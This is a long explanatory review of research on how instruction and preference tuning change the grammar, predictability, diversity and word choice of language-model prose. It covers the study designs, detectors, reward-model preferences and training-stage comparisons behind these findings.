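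Tuned Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, which clustered at about −30 on the first dimension and 7.5 on the fourth, regardless of genre. An average shift can therefore combine a small change in most texts with complete failure in a few. Other tuned models exaggerated the style they were continuing. In one memoir about hope, the base Llama continued in plain, hesitant sentences like the original's, while GPT-4.5 used strings of adjectives, calling hope "brave, grounding, life-giving".

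Most models' texts became more informational, more explicit in reference and less abstract in Biber's sense. This fits the counts by Reinhart and colleagues, because nominalisations and phrasal coordination are features of explicit reference, and passives, which GPT-4o avoids, are features of abstract style. The shift towards explicit reference, Biber's third dimension, is less certain because Milička and colleagues label its poles in the opposite order from Biber's loadings. If they read the direction from the sign of the score, the models may instead have moved the same distance towards situation-dependent reference.

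Scores on the second dimension, narrative versus non-narrative, hardly changed in most models, but the grammar of their stories may still differ from that of human stories. Past-tense verbs and present participial clauses both raise a text's narrative score, and tuned models tend to use fewer past-tense verbs and more present participial clauses. These changes could partly cancel out, giving a text with unusual grammar a normal score. Researchers therefore need to examine the individual features as well as the dimensions.

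Temperature had no systematic effect on these scores. A model usually had a similar profile at temperatures 0 and 1, even though it chose different words. GPT-3.5 Turbo in completion mode, which continues text without a chat, was a clear exception. It imitated English style very well at temperature 1 but was second to last in the whole ranking at temperature 0.

The system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, mattered more. When Milička and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo's one-paragraph prompt with the long one OpenAI used for ChatGPT, the model's style moved closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A system prompt can therefore change the grammar of a continuation even when the model stays the same.

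### Fiction and Czech

The size of the difference varies by genre, which the averages don't show. Milička and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's completion mode with its chat mode and found that the two differed mainly in fiction, including humour, mysteries and romance. Press articles and academic texts scored almost the same in both modes on the first two dimensions. An assistant's usual style is close to that of informational prose, so a shift towards it would be less noticeable in a news report than in a love story. However, the completion version had also gone through preference training, so the study compared two ways of using tuned models rather than a base model with its tuned version.

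The researchers analyzed Czech with a separate model of the language, which has 137 features and eight dimensions. The shifts were much larger than in English. Claude 3 Opus had the smallest overall shift in Czech, at almost 40, and even the worst models in English barely exceeded that. Some models differed from human style on all eight dimensions, which never happened in English.

The English and Czech figures are not strictly comparable. A total over eight dimensions will be about 15% larger than one over six if the typical shift per dimension is the same, and the standard error used for scaling depends on the number and stability of the human texts. Still, these differences would have to be very large to explain why the best result in Czech was about as bad as the worst in English. A more likely reason is that Czech makes up only a tiny part of most training data.

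Milička and colleagues could not determine whether tuning moves Czech text further from human style, because they had no working base model to compare. Base models tended to repeat fragments or switch to English, and Llama 3.1 produced no usable Czech in either version. That left only GPT-3.5 Turbo's completion mode, which shifted from human style about as much overall as its chat mode did. The evidence that base models are closer to human style therefore comes only from English.

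### Conversation, instructions and news

A continuation task gives the model 500 words in the right style to copy. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* instead uses prompts that describe a situation, such as who is talking and what about, and the model must infer the appropriate style. It tests seven tuned open models and no base models, since base models tend not to follow such instructions.

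To compare two collections of texts, the paper gives each pair of texts a similarity between 0 and 1, based on their 67 features. It then adds the average similarity among the human texts to the average among the model's texts, and subtracts twice the average similarity between a human and a model text. If these averages were 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5, the score would be 0.6 + 0.7 − (2 × 0.5) = 0.3. Two collections with the same style would score close to 0. Different samples of 600 human texts scored at most about 0.0025 against each other, and every model scored higher than that against the human texts in every register.

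The table shows which models came closest to human text in each register, and how often a simple classifier could distinguish human from model text by its grammar.

| Register | Closest to human style | Classifier accuracy | Notable differences in model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Qwen 3 models | 98.8% | less involved |
| Academic introductions | Apertus 70B | 95.1% | more narrative, except from Apertus |
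| How-to guides | Apertus 70B | 92.0% | less persuasive |
| Stories | Qwen 3 models | 92.3% | less persuasive |
| BBC news | Qwen 3 models | 95.4% | more "that" clauses as subjects |

Conversation was the hardest register for the models to imitate. Their speakers sounded more like writers and used constructions such as "the bus on which I met her" more often than real speakers, who would normally put the "on" at the end. A single classifier for all five registers was right 88.1% of the time, less often than any of the classifiers specialised for one register. A rate of nominalisation that suggests AI authorship in a conversation may be normal in a research paper.

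All seven models used longer words than people did in all five registers. They also tended to use more present participial clauses, nominalisations and adjectives before nouns, though the Qwen models did not do this in stories. They used the past tense less often than people did, except in stories by Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. These exceptions make grammar a less reliable sign of AI authorship in fiction, where the Qwen models lacked several of the best-documented marks.

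The prompts may have exaggerated the gap. Each one began the model's reply with "Certainly, here is my answer:", so even a story was written as part of an assistant's response. Changing the wording and tone of the prompts for conversation barely changed the models' ranking, but at least one of those variants also began the reply in an assistant's voice. Showing the models up to three human examples usually helped only a little and brought no model within the human range.

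Larger models were not reliably closer to human grammar. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than several much larger models in most registers, and in the experiment by Reinhart and colleagues, the 70-billion-parameter Llamas showed largely the same deviations as the small ones. Newer models had no consistent advantage either. In the English ranking by Milička and colleagues, davinci-002 imitated style better than many later chatbots. None of these comparisons includes models released after 2025, so they cannot show whether developers have since corrected these deviations.

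## Is assistant-tuned text more uniform and predictable?

People who call AI prose uniform may mean that its rhythm is even from one sentence to the next, that a model gives almost the same answer whenever someone asks the same question, or that its texts resemble one another whatever the topic. A text can have one of these properties without the others. For example, a program that always printed the same poem would have no variety in its answers, even if the poem's rhythm was irregular. There is good evidence that tuning makes most models' word choices more predictable, as measured by the models' own probabilities, and some evidence that it makes their answers less varied. There is hardly any evidence on whether tuning makes rhythm more even, although even rhythm is the best known of the three properties.

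### How burstiness became a test for AI

In January 2023, Edward Tian, a student at Princeton University, released the first version of the detector GPTZero. KQED reported that more than 30,000 people tried it within a week and that it crashed under the load. GPTZero scored texts on perplexity and burstiness, and news coverage introduced both terms to a wide audience.

Tian, in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*, defines burstiness as how much perplexity and writing patterns vary over a document. He argues that people vary their wording, whereas a model chooses every word by the same rule, so its text is equally predictable throughout. The Daily Princetonian also described burstiness as a comparison of perplexity across sentences, but Smithsonian Magazine told its readers to look for varied sentence length. Many researchers now use the word to mean variation in sentence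 length. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), for example, calculates burstiness as the standard deviation of a text's sentence lengths divided by their mean.

GPTZero stopped using burstiness and perplexity in autumn 2023, when it switched to deep learning, according to its help page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?* (updated July 2026). Even before that, burstiness was one of several features and had no set threshold. Yet *SOGPTSpotter* (2026), a study of ChatGPT answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, still describes GPTZero as relying on burstiness and perplexity.

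Tian's argument applies to both tuned and base models, because both choose words by the same rule. But using one rule doesn't make a text uniform, because the probabilities the rule is applied to change at every step. Only measurements can show whether model text is less bursty than human text, and whether tuning is the cause.

### Sentence length

Sentence length tends to vary less in model text than in human text. *Can You Detect the Difference?* (2025) compared human-written scientific abstracts with versions rephrased by a Llama model and by LLaDA, which refines a whole passage in steps instead of writing from left to right. Both models produced more even sentence lengths than the human originals. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) reports a similar difference in the line lengths of poems. But both studies compare models with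 people, so they cannot show what tuning contributes.

The closest thing to a comparison of base and tuned models is *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026). It compares the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles with versions written by six base models from 2023 and six newer tuned models, including GPT-4o. The table shows its figures for sentence length.

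| Writer | Average length in tokens | Sentences of 15 tokens or fewer | Fragments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*, 2023 and 2025 | 22 | 32–33% | 12–13% |
| Base models, 2023 | 18–19 | 35–39% | 10–13% |
| Tuned models, 2025 | 26–30 | 1–4% | 2% |

The tuned models wrote almost no short sentences, while the base models used slightly more of them than journalists did. On its own, this would make the rhythm of the tuned text more even, but the table does not show how much the remaining sentences varied in length.

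The prompts may also explain part of the drop in short sentences. The base models continued from a headline and the first three words of the article. The tuned models received the same material with instructions to write one paragraph of, for example, two or three sentences, and fitting a news story into so few sentences tends to make them long. Model size is a less likely explanation, because the share of short sentences in text from Mistral's 7-billion-parameter models fell from 38% in the base version to 4% in a later, tuned version.

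### Variation in surprisal

The older definition of burstiness concerns surprisal. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), AI essays had lower average surprisal than human essays and varied less in surprisal from token to token.

*Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect these two differences together. It divides tokens into a head, which the scoring model considers likely, and a tail of unlikely ones. Let γ be the share of a text's tokens that fall in the tail, and let μ and σ² be the mean and variance of the log-probabilities in each group. If these means and variances are the same for human and AI text, the variance of human text exceeds that of AI text by

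(γ_H − γ_AI)(σ²_tail − σ²_head) + [γ_H(1 − γ_H) − γ_AI(1 − γ_AI)](μ_tail − μ_head)²

Suppose that 20% of a person's tokens and 10% of a model's are in the tail, that the variance is 4 in the tail and 1 in the head, and that the two means are 5 apart. The human text then has 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 more variance within the head and tail, and (0.16 − 0.09) × 25 = 1.75 more from the distance between their means. Most of the extra variation in this example therefore comes from the difference between ordinary words and rare ones.

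The same 10-point difference in tail tokens also raises the average surprisal of the human text by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Under these assumptions, low perplexity and low burstiness both come from a shortage of unlikely words, so they are not independent clues to AI authorship. If tuning makes a model choose fewer unlikely words, its burstiness should also fall, but neither study compares the variation in surprisal of a base model and its tuned version.

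*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) conjectures the opposite for entropy, that it rises and falls more sharply in machine text than in human text. This is because machine text alternates between predictable stretches and "forking tokens", points where the text could continue in several directions. On this account, instructions to the model should make the swings larger. Both accounts can be right, because an unlikely word at a predictable point causes a spike in surprisal without changing the entropy there.

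### The loss of entropy in fiction

Average predictability has been easier to test than burstiness. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, listed low entropy as a characteristic of RLHF models. It also noted that base models' probabilities often match real-world frequencies, and that RLHF can skew them towards the likelier answers.

*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested this on short stories from *The New Yorker* and from workshops for skilled writers. A model received a story up to a certain point and wrote a continuation with exactly as many tokens as the author's next sentence. It then scored both its own continuation and the author's sentence. Base and tuned models received the same bare story with no chat template. This removes the differences in prompting that complicate other comparisons of matched continuations,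 but it also means the tuned models were not tested in the format in which people normally use them.

Sui sampled at temperature 1 with no top-p cut-off, so the average surprisal of a model's own text estimates its entropy. A decrease after tuning means that the model has fewer likely choices at each step. Sui compared 11 pairs of base and tuned models on two collections of stories, and this surprisal fell significantly in 18 of the 22 comparisons. The table gives some of the results for the *New Yorker* stories as perplexities.

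| Model | Base version | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.14 | 2.14 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 3.27 | 2.43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 3.21 | 2.48 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 2.82 | 2.64 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 2.87 | 3.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.01 | 3.35 |

Tuning reduced Gemma 3 4B's choices per token from the equivalent of about three equally likely options to about two. All four exceptions came from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B, which both became slightly less predictable. Reinhart and colleagues found clear grammatical marks of the assistant style in tuned Llama 3 8B, an earlier model in the same series as Llama 3.1. If Llama 3.1 has them too, a model can acquire the assistant's grammar without becoming more predictable.

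Sui also measured the gap in predictability between human and model text. The human author's sentence was 2.1 to 2.3 times as surprising as the model's own for base models, and 2.0 to 3.9 times for tuned models. Tuning widened the gap significantly in 18 of the 22 comparisons by average surprisal, and in 20 by perplexity. But tuning can also widen the gap by making human writing more surprising to the model. This accounts for roughly half of the increase for Gemma 3 4B on the *New Yorker* stories, so the surprisal of the model's own text is better evidence of lost entropy.

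The effect was smaller in larger models. In the OLMo 2 family, tuning increased the surprisal ratio by 38% at 7 billion parameters and by 8% at 32 billion, and the largest models in the OLMo 3 and Gemma 3 families also changed less than the smallest. None of the models Sui tested had more than 32 billion parameters, so these results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. Raising the temperature to 1.5 left the gap almost unchanged in three of the four tuned models that Sui tried, and made the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, incoherent.

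Text looks more predictable to the model that wrote it, because that model chose words to which it assigns high probability. Sui therefore used a tuned Llama 3.1 8B to score sentences written by four other tuned models. When those models scored their own sentences, human text was 3.2 to 3.9 times as surprising, but when Llama did the scoring, the ratio was only 1.02 to 1.16. So most of the original gap came from models scoring their own output. With a likelihood detector that uses a different model, tuned text may score as only slightly more predictable than human text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) also reports that perplexity points in a counter-intuitive direction for modern models.

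Sui did not have the independent model score any base-model text, so the evidence that tuning widens the gap comes from self-scoring. Self-scoring suits the narrower question of how tuning changes a model's own probabilities, and the answer to that is clear for nine of the eleven pairs.

Results on a different measure were more robust under the independent scorer. Sui calculated how much more probable each sentence was given the preceding story than on its own. The increase was larger for the models' sentences than for the authors', which suggests that the models kept closer to what the story had led readers to expect. Tuning strengthened this tendency in 14 of the 22 comparisons, a less consistent result than for surprisal.

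Preference training rewards a model for narrowing its choices. If the reward model scores one answer slightly above another, the language model gets the most reward by always giving the higher-scoring one, even if only 55% of raters would prefer it. Sui also blames the penalty that RLHF developers apply when a model moves too far from its starting point, but this penalty seems more likely to limit the loss of variety than to cause it, because it pulls the model back towards its earlier, more varied output.

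### Several answers to one prompt

The entropy of a whole answer is the sum of the average entropies of its tokens, so a model with lower entropy at each token will tend to give a smaller range of answers. But this total combines variation in wording with variation in meaning. A model could compare time to a river in a hundred different wordings and still express only one idea. Researchers therefore collect several answers to the same prompt and compare both their wording and their meaning.

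Kirk and colleagues (2024) compared models trained with RLHF to models that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning. According to Gude and colleagues' summary, the RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar inputs, but their outputs were significantly less diverse. Kirk and colleagues measured diversity by counting word sequences, comparing numerical representations of meaning, and checking whether statements implied or contradicted each other. Their result concerns the effect of adding preference training and doesn't measure the full difference from a base model.

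*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracks the loss of diversity through 13 versions of the more recent OLMo 3, using 15 tasks and four diversity measures. It finds that the same training method can reduce diversity by different amounts depending on the data. It also traces the loss to the model's weights rather than to the format in which some versions reason step by step before answering. West and Potts (2025), cited by Sui, also found that base models retain more creative diversity than tuned ones.

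*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) made the broader claim that different models also give similar answers to open-ended questions. In its best-known example, the models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fell into just two clusters.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined the work in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* and found that the answers did not form two clusters. They tested this with several methods, including labeling each answer by what it compared time to. They also object to the baseline, the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, even if two people wrote them independently.

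Suppose that two models' answers to one prompt have a similarity of 0.8, two people's answers 0.7, and answers to unrelated prompts 0.1. The models look almost identical when compared with the unrelated answers, but they are only slightly more alike than people are. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that much of the reported similarity comes from answering the same prompt, but not all of it. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. To find out how much of the remaining similarity comes from tuning, researchers would need base models' answers to the same prompts.

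### Two generations of models on the news

A model may also use a narrow range of language across thousands of texts on different topics. Gude and colleagues measured this in their news paragraphs with the English Resource Grammar, a detailed grammar that linguists wrote by hand. It assigns every phrase a construction, such as an adjective followed by a noun, and every word a lexical type, such as a verb that takes a noun as its object.

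They then applied two diversity measures from ecology, treating constructions and lexical types as species. The Shannon index is −Σ *p* ln *p*, where *p* is the share of each type. This is the formula for entropy, but here it describes a whole collection of text instead of a single next token. The Simpson index, 1 − Σ *p*², is the probability that two items picked at random belong to different types. If a writer used four constructions equally often, the Shannon index would be 1.39 and the Simpson index 0.75. If one construction made up 70% of the total and the other three 10% each, the indices would fall to 0.94 and 0.48.

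Journalists used the most varied constructions, followed by the 2023 base models and then the newer tuned models. The base models had the most varied lexical types, ahead of even the journalists, but this variety fell sharply in the tuned models. The journalists' figures hardly changed between 2023 and 2025. The tuned models also used a much narrower range of punctuation and avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements. GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone, so it seldom used one of the most common constructions in news writing, a person followed by "said".

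These sentences were also easier for the grammar to analyse. For sentences of 31 to 35 tokens, a computer took 8 to 10 seconds per sentence on the tuned models' text, 11 to 14 on the base models' and 13 on the journalists'. The tuned models' longer sentences were therefore not more complex.

Gude and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning causes the narrowing, but the two groups of models they compare also differ in age, pretraining data, prompts and, for the most part, size. A request for a short paragraph by a professional journalist may itself discourage quotations and fragments. The base models' high lexical diversity is not necessarily good. Personal pronouns and conversational particles were especially typical of their text, so some of it may have drifted away from news.

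Base models may also be uniform. Gude and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Zamaraeva and colleagues (2025) analysed the 2023 texts and found that human writers differed more from one another than from any of the models. So even a model without instruction tuning wrote somewhat like an average writer.

### Copying the other speaker's grammar

If tuning gave a model one fixed style, the model should adapt less to the person it is talking to. *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (Eberstadt, 2026) tested how far models copy the grammar of the preceding turn in a conversation. Eight base models from the Llama and Gemma families and their tuned versions replaced one of the two speakers in 707 English dialogues. A program broke each turn into grammatical rules, such as a sentence consisting of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and checked which rules recurred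 in the reply.

Base models' replies contained 14 to 17% of the grammatical rules in the preceding turn, and tuned models' replies contained 19 to 26%. The share rose in all eight pairs, and every tuned model's replies overlapped more with the preceding turn than the human reply did. This doesn't necessarily mean that tuning increased copying, because the tuned models' replies also overlapped more with turns from unrelated conversations. They contained more grammatical structure, and a reply with more structure will share more rules with almost any text.

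After Eberstadt controlled for the amount of structure in the reply, tuned models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a rule than base models. Base models had 2 to 2.5 times the human odds, five of the tuned models had 1.2 to 1.7 times, and the other three did not differ detectably from people. The paper's full title says that tuned models show no more of this conditional reuse than humans, but this is strictly true of only those three. The adjustment is only descriptive, because a model determines the structure of its reply while writing it.

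The comparison with unrelated turns tests more directly for a fixed style. The odds of grammatical overlap were higher with the real preceding turn than with an unrelated one, by a factor of about 3.2 for base models and 2.4 for tuned models, so tuned models' grammar depended less on what the other speaker had just said. Some of this dependence comes from shared topics rather than grammar, and the dialogues were short exchanges from websites for learners of English, with model replies capped at 40 tokens. Tuning also made replies closer in meaning to the preceding turn in all eight pairs, even though they followed its grammar less.

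## Which stage of training produces the style?

Comparing a base model with its tuned version treats post-training as a single step, although it has several stages. The assistant style could come from any of these stages, from pretraining, or from the way people run the finished model. The table lists the main candidates and what researchers should find if each were the main cause.

| Candidate cause | What it predicts |
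|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Base models already write in the style, and its favourite words are common in their training text. |
| Supervised examples | The style appears after supervised fine-tuning and changes with the example answers. |
| Rater preference | The style grows during preference training, and people choose answers that have it. |
| Reward-model quirks | The style grows during preference training even if people are indifferent to it. |
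| Chat template | A tuned model loses the style when it receives plain text without the template. |
| Decoding | Base and tuned models write alike when the program picks tokens in the same way. |

Comparisons of matched continuations already count against three of these explanations. Decoding can't be the main cause, because base and tuned models still differ when researchers use the same settings for both. Pretraining data can't explain the gap alone, because the Llama base models used most grammatical features about as often as people did. The chat template may contribute, but in Sui's experiment most tuned models were more predictable than their base versions even without a template. When Anand and colleagues gave three tuned models the same plain text as their base versions, detectors still flagged the tuned output 31 to 90 percentage points more often. The remaining candidates are supervised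 examples, raters and reward models, which may well act together.

### The search for the cause of "delve"

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tried to rule out possible causes of ChatGPT's overuse of certain words. To find these words, they first took the 50 whose frequency in PubMed abstracts had risen most between 2020 and 2024, skipping any with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of real ones, and kept the 21 words that it used significantly more often than the human authors had.

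ChatGPT's frequent use of the 21 words probably doesn't just reproduce their frequency in its pretraining data. OpenAI has not published that data, so Juzek and Ward checked the words in likely sources, including Wikipedia, arXiv abstracts and a collection consisting mostly of news. ChatGPT used the words far more often than any of these sources did.

To test whether the model's architecture and algorithms produce the style, the researchers compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which largely share both. They calculated each version's per-word entropy on the human abstracts and on ChatGPT's. Lower entropy means the words are more predictable to that version.

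| Abstracts | Llama 2 base | Llama 2 chat |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.616 | 1.051 |
| ChatGPT | 1.633 | 0.886 |

The two kinds of abstract were about equally predictable to the base version, while ChatGPT's were clearly more predictable to the chat version. This suggests that the cause is tuning rather than architecture. But ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in many ways besides the 21 words, so the result concerns its style in general. The published formula also weights each log-probability by the probability itself, so the figures may not measure how predictable the actual words were to each model.

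Finally, Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between pairs of abstracts by ChatGPT, one with several of the 21 words and one with none. Participants showed no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they chose the other abstract about 58% of the time. Some may have learned to associate the word with AI. The instructions to use these words may also have made the abstracts worse, because ChatGPT had to fit in words like "surpasses" even when the paper made no such comparison.

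### Testing what raters prefer

The follow-up, Juzek and Ward's *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoids forcing words into a text. To find the words that tuning promotes, it first had the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the same texts, the first half of each of 9,853 PubMed abstracts from 2020. Each model produced more than two million words. After using GPT-4o to remove repetitive loops and chatty comments, Juzek and Ward compared how often each word appeared in the two collections.

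| Word | Base model, per million | Tuned model, per million |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

A rate of 0.6 per million corresponds to only one or two uses, so the exact ratios mean little. "Radar" is on the list only because a few of the abstracts were about radar. The list as a whole is more reliable. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of them more often than humans did in the second halves of their abstracts. The list includes 28 of the 32 words that earlier studies had associated with AI.

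Juzek and Ward attribute these words mainly to learning from human feedback, their term for RLHF and DPO together. The comparison can't separate the effects of preference training from those of supervised fine-tuning, which Llama also went through, so they tested directly whether people prefer texts containing the words.

The tuned Llama wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. Juzek and Ward scored each version by its words, giving more points for words that tuning had promoted more strongly. They removed all versions with any of the 21 best-known AI words, such as "delve", then selected 30 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring version of the same abstract that were similar in length. They recruited 400 participants from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because AI companies often hire raters there. Nearly half of the ratings failed checks on attention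 and reading speed, which left 4,039.

Participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time. The main significance test (p < 0.01) overstates the evidence for this small preference because it treats every rating as independent, although each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they tested whether its estimate of 52.4% differs from zero rather than from 50%, the value expected if participants had no preference. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so a preference at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in eight.

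Participants chose the high-scoring version least often when it contained "nuanced", the word that tuning promoted most. They chose it in only 46.6% of those pairs, compared with 54.5% of the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards and suggest that "nuanced", like "delve", may have put some readers off.

### From a slight preference to heavy overuse

Preference training could turn even a slight preference into heavy overuse. Under the reward formula used in RLHF, an answer preferred 52.4% of the time has a reward lead of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.1 points. Ideally, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(r/β), where *r* is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With β = 0.05, a lead of 0.1 makes the favoured answer about seven times as likely, relative to the other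 answer, as it was before training.

The main objection to blaming raters' taste is that a reward model may learn to favour a word that no rater likes, and the same arithmetic applies even if the word's lead is a mistake. For example, if raters prefer careful answers, and careful answers often contain "nuanced", the reward model may reward the word itself. OpenAI's reward for a nerdy personality favoured mentions of goblins in a similar way. Juzek and Ward acknowledge a related problem in their experiment, where the high-scoring abstracts may have had other attractive features, such as particular sentence patterns.

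There is direct evidence of such a quirk in reward models. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) examines the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"), whose English counterpart many readers associate with chatbots. Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. In 52.8% of 307 uses, the contrast was correct but unnecessary, usually because nobody had suggested X or because the answer had already ruled it out.

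Peng and colleagues then reordered the sentences to "Y, not X", which keeps the content. Even where the contrast was unnecessary, three of five reward models preferred the original order in 68 to 77% of the comparisons that weren't ties. A fourth preferred it less strongly, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. One answer said that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not because he finally won, but because of what he had given for it over two decades. An AI judge called this "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it because it read "smoothly and passionately". The experiment had no human readers, so it doesn't show whether the reward models learned this preference from people or developed it on their own.

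A popular explanation is that the overused words come from the raters' dialect. In a 2024 *Guardian* column, Alex Hern connected AI English with outsourced work in Africa, and others have claimed that "delve" is common in Nigerian English. In their first study, Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and did not find them especially common in any variety. But most of the corpus's collections contain only about a million words, too few to compare the frequencies of rare words reliably.

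The 2025 experiment can't settle this either, because about 90% of its participants were from Africa and it had no comparison group from Britain or the United States. Juzek and Ward also consider age as a possible factor, since raters tend to be young and most of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. People who have to quickly judge unfamiliar texts may also treat certain words as a sign of quality, in which case raters anywhere might choose the same ones.

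### Token-by-token comparison

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) studied how much tuning changes a model's output. They used tuned models to answer 1,000 prompts, always picking the most likely token. At each position, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's token.

The base model ranked the tuned model's chosen token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. In one answer, the base model would also have picked "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the breed's size. Across three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, only about 5 to 8% of tokens fell outside the base model's top three. Many of these were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to refusals and apologies. They were concentrated near the beginning of an answer. Once an answer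 had started with "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could continue it fluently.

These percentages understate the difference between the models' own texts. At every position, the base model is given the tuned model's answer up to that point, and any good text predictor will continue assistant prose in the same style. Rankings also don't capture all changes in probability. If tuning raises a token's probability from 40% to 95%, the token may rank first both times, even though the combined probability of all other tokens has fallen from 60% to 5%. Finally, rare words have little effect on averages over all tokens. In Juzek and Ward's data, the tuned Llama used "nuanced" about once every 19,000 words, so even an eightyfold increase would barely change Lin and colleagues' figures.

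Lin and colleagues also got assistant-like answers from base models without tuning them. Their prompt described a helpful, polite and honest assistant, then gave three example questions with answers. The example answers engaged with the question, listed numbered points where appropriate and ended with a short summary. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the models' answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and engagement.

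| Model and method | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base, question in a simple template | 2.90 |
| Llama 2 7B base, plain examples | 3.18 |
| Llama 2 7B base, three styled examples | 4.33 |
| Llama 2 7B, tuned | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B base, three styled examples | 4.63 |
| Mistral 7B, tuned | 4.44 |

The ratings measure quality rather than style, and AI judges may score text higher just because it has the assistant style. But the difference between plain and styled examples suggests that a base model can adopt this style from about a page of text. Tuning therefore seems mostly to make a style the base model could already produce its default. It can also exaggerate that style, since ChatGPT used its characteristic words far more often than any of the likely sources that Juzek and Ward checked.

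### A trace in the model's activations

If tuning mostly selects a style the base model already had, that selection might leave a simple trace inside the model. Anand and colleagues looked for one in the activations, the long lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a direction in that space sometimes corresponds to a recognisable property of the output.

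In most of the 11 tuned models tested, a single direction accounted for part of the assistant style. Suppressing it made the text plainer and less likely to be flagged by detectors, whereas suppressing random directions had little effect. In one story, a storm "rolling in like an endless ocean of dark clouds" became rain that "came down so hard as we walked through it". Suppressing the direction also made some texts less fluent or less relevant, so it affected more than style.

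The effect was large in seven of the models, including Llama 3.1 8B and most of the Qwen 2.5 models, and moderate in Mistral 7B. It was small in the smallest Qwen model and almost absent in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3. Detectors still recognised the normal output of Tülu 3 and OLMo 3 about as easily as that of the other models, so a model can have the style without the style depending on one direction.

The Tülu 3 results also show why this method can't easily identify the responsible stage. The direction had a strong effect in most types of text after supervised fine-tuning, but hardly any after DPO, except in news articles. Anand and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning introduces the most stable part of the signature. But the final model's text was just as recognisable, so DPO may have spread the style over more of the network rather than adding little to it.

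Anand and colleagues warn that they have not isolated the effect of any one part of post-training. The style could come from the instruction data, the preference objective, safety rules, the chat template or formatting conventions, and pretraining may also contribute.

### From one checkpoint to the next

The Allen Institute publishes its OLMo and Tülu models at several stages of training, so researchers can track a stylistic habit from one stage to the next. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's answers to the same prompts after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and after final reinforcement learning on checkable problems. Many of the differences between the two models in openings, closings and headings were already pronounced after supervised fine-tuning. These differences grew in the later stages, while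 differences in list density shrank.

The content of the answers converged at the same time. The average distance between the two models' answers, based on numerical representations of meaning, fell from 0.252 to 0.172 during DPO and to 0.164 in the final stage. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training each affected both format and style. However, Qiu and colleagues had to prompt the base models differently, so they could use them only as a rough reference.

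Peng and colleagues found that "not X, but Y" became more frequent after supervised fine-tuning in all five model families they tested. It rose again after DPO in Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, the only two families with a DPO checkpoint. In Tülu 3's preference data, preferred answers were 14.7% more likely than rejected ones to contain the construction. In OLMo 2's, they were 26.5% more likely. But these training recipes did not reproduce the overuse found in commercial models. Ten of the 12 open-model checkpoints used the construction fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for human writers and 2.4 to 8.7 for the commercial models.

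*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports a larger change in OLMo 1B, where the average amplification of 24 stylistic features rose from 808% in the base version to 10,460% in the tuned one. Most of the tuned average comes from headings alone, at 209,675%. The number of features that diverged significantly from human text rose only from 18 to 22, so this small base model was already far from human style by the paper's measures.

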